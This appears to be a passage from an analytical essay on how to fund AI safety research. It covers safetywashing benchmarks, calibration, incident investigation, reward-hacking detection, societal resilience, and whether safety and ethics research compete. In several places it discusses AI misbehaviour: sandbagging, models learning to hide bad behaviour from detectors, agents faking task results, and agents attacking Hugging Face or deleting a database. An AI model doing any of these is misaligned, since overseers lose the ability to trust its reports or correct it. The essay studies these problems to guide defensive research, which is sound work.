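| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

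For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore measured much the same thing as ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents gains on tests like these as progress on safety.

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA would probably have risen without any safety research, which matters for funding decisions. Sycophancy was getting worse as models improved, so it needed research of its own. A high correlation with capability shows only that more capable models make fewer mistakes. The best model may still make far too many, so the problem may not disappear soon.

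The evidence from newer models is less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more were better at completing retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in an expanded comparison of 40 models, but the samples were too small to tell whether the change was real. The study therefore does not establish that more knowledgeable models behave worse, but it gives no sign that knowledge alone makes them behave better. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety from one developer to another.

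Wang and colleagues found that how safe a model appears depends heavily on the test. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. But on another test, which asks models to judge records of agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on that test's headline score.

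There is some evidence that dedicated safety work achieves things that general progress does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, reports that safety training made models much less vulnerable than their general improvement would predict. This suggests that the funding formula should treat the responsiveness of safety problems to extra work as well above zero, at least for the faults researchers have targeted.

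### When fewer mistakes help a misaligned system

Research that prevents mistakes could also make a misaligned system more effective. Jha and colleagues use the example of hallucination. People worried about misinformation want models to invent fewer facts, but those worried about an AI takeover may object because a system with more accurate beliefs is better at carrying out any plan, including a harmful one. Similarly, a model that understands its situation better should make fewer mistakes, but it may also become better at "sandbagging", deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

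Even work against sycophancy can create this conflict. A model may need better access to facts to contradict a user who believes in an imaginary scientific discovery, and that access could also make it more aware of its situation. A model that overrides its users' beliefs also gives its developer more influence over those users. Jha and colleagues also mention that a model trained to produce reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to hide its intentions while the undesirable behaviour continues.

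Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a related conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, but they argue that it is not inevitable. In principle, some ways of aligning AI would not make it more useful to criminals. They also recommend measures that don't depend on alignment, such as better governance and controls on what AI systems can do.

How much the conflict matters depends on how much harm misalignment is expected to cause. In one of the invented examples in the previous section, capability failures cost $2 million a year and misalignment cost $1 million. Halving the number of mistakes would save $1 million, so harm from misalignment would have to double to cancel the benefit. But if a small chance of disaster raised the expected harm from misalignment to $11 million, an increase of about 9% would be enough:

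$1 million ÷ $11 million ≈ 9%

Jha and colleagues propose measuring the effect. Researchers could test whether methods that reduce hallucination also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive its developers, and whether models that are more aware of their situation are better at sandbagging. Until there are results, the objection is a weak reason to refuse a grant for reducing hallucination. AI companies will work on that problem anyway, so a refusal would delay the benefits slightly without keeping models less capable for long. The objection better supports funding safeguards against misalignment at the same time.

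### Research that serves both aims

Honest reporting of uncertainty would reduce both mistakes and bluffing. If a model reports that it is unsure about a diagnosis, the user has a reason to check before acting on it. A model that reports its uncertainty honestly also no longer guesses just to get a better score from a grader. Shah and colleagues include better uncertainty estimates among the techniques that would strengthen their defences against misalignment.

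A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy in chat models, so greater skill is unlikely to fix poor calibration by itself. Calibration was also worse in chat models than in their base models.

Researchers have to choose the measure carefully. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer to a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 60% right, while another is 90% sure and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, so lower is better:

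0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

A model can get a much better Brier score by becoming more accurate, without becoming more honest about its uncertainty. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores tracked accuracy almost perfectly across chat models. A funder who paid for better Brier scores might therefore get ordinary capability research.

**Testing in real use** finds problems that laboratory tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. *AI as Normal Technology* describes how Epic's sepsis model looked accurate in the company's own tests but did much worse in hospitals. Monitoring AI agents in real use would show how often they misread instructions and how often they ignore them. Misaligned actions may be too rare to appear in a small trial, so records from millions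 of ordinary tasks could be the only way to estimate their frequency. Releasing a system in stages limits the damage while developers collect those records.

**Incident investigation** is useful because nobody knows at the start which kind of failure occurred. The log from Uber's car showed that its software had repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg. Some of OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that they should not attack Hugging Face. Investigators could explain both failures because they had detailed records. If companies had to keep such records and share them with an independent investigator, fewer cases would remain as unclear as Replit's deleted database or the two Teslas that stopped in traffic. Better explanations would also make the labels in incident databases more reliable.

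**Detection of reward hacking** reduces misalignment most directly, because developers can stop rewarding the cheating they find. It also exposes capability failures. When an agent fakes the result of a task it can't do, catching the fake shows the user that the work is unfinished and shows the developer what the model still can't do. However, Shah and colleagues warn that if the same detector is used for training, a model might learn to hide bad behaviour from it instead of giving it up. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to check the results.

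Jha and colleagues add two more candidates: filtering harmful material out of training data and having outsiders evaluate models. They caution that "evaluation" can mean very different things. An auditor might carefully test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the regulator's main concern was racial bias.

### Preparing for failures of any kind

Another option is to build resilience, meaning society's ability to cope when AI goes wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. Their essay announces STABL, a non-profit that will study how to improve resilience, measure AI's benefits and harms, and track its progress at automating AI research.

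If highly capable models remain widely available, as expected, society can't rely on every developer aligning its models or on keeping powerful models away from dangerous people. Resilience also helps without anyone having to predict the cause of a failure. A hospital that can still operate using paper records is better protected whether its AI system makes a mistake, pursues the wrong goal or is hacked.

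The need is most obvious in essential services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. One expert in the MIT survey expected unreliable AI to cause a catastrophe only if fragile systems ran infrastructure or defence without a backup, so backups would directly address that danger.

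Resilience may not stay neglected for long. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. The article also mentions a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation for "societal resilience", although that sum may cover other aims. If much of this money does go to resilience, a later grant will achieve less there than one made today.

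Backups also do little about harm that builds up slowly. They would not help a patient whose risk score is too low, or someone whose feed makes them a little angrier every day, because nothing visibly breaks. Reducing those harms requires measuring the damage and changing what the system optimises.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics of AI safety research often argue that fear of future disasters draws attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation.

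*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

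The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In all groups, people considered these present harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

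A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, because the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, not how governments and foundations spend money. A person can easily worry about two problems at once, but money a foundation spends on one can't be spent on the other. Existential risk and present harm also don't correspond exactly to misalignment and capability failure. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users causes present harm through misalignment.

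Roytburg and Miller provide evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own communities. In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random.

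This separation does not show that either community has taken resources from the other. They published almost the same number of papers at these conferences, and both are tiny compared with the rest of AI research. Funding for either could come from the much larger effort to make AI more capable, without taking money from the other.

Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to work together more, for instance on tests that require a model to resist manipulation and treat different groups fairly at the same time. Jha and colleagues consider plans to unify the fields premature, because data on who works with whom can't show whether the fields' aims are compatible. They prefer separate groups of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. Incident investigation may be a good place to start, since a specialist in bias and a specialist in reward hacking can examine the same log without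 first agreeing on which problem matters more.
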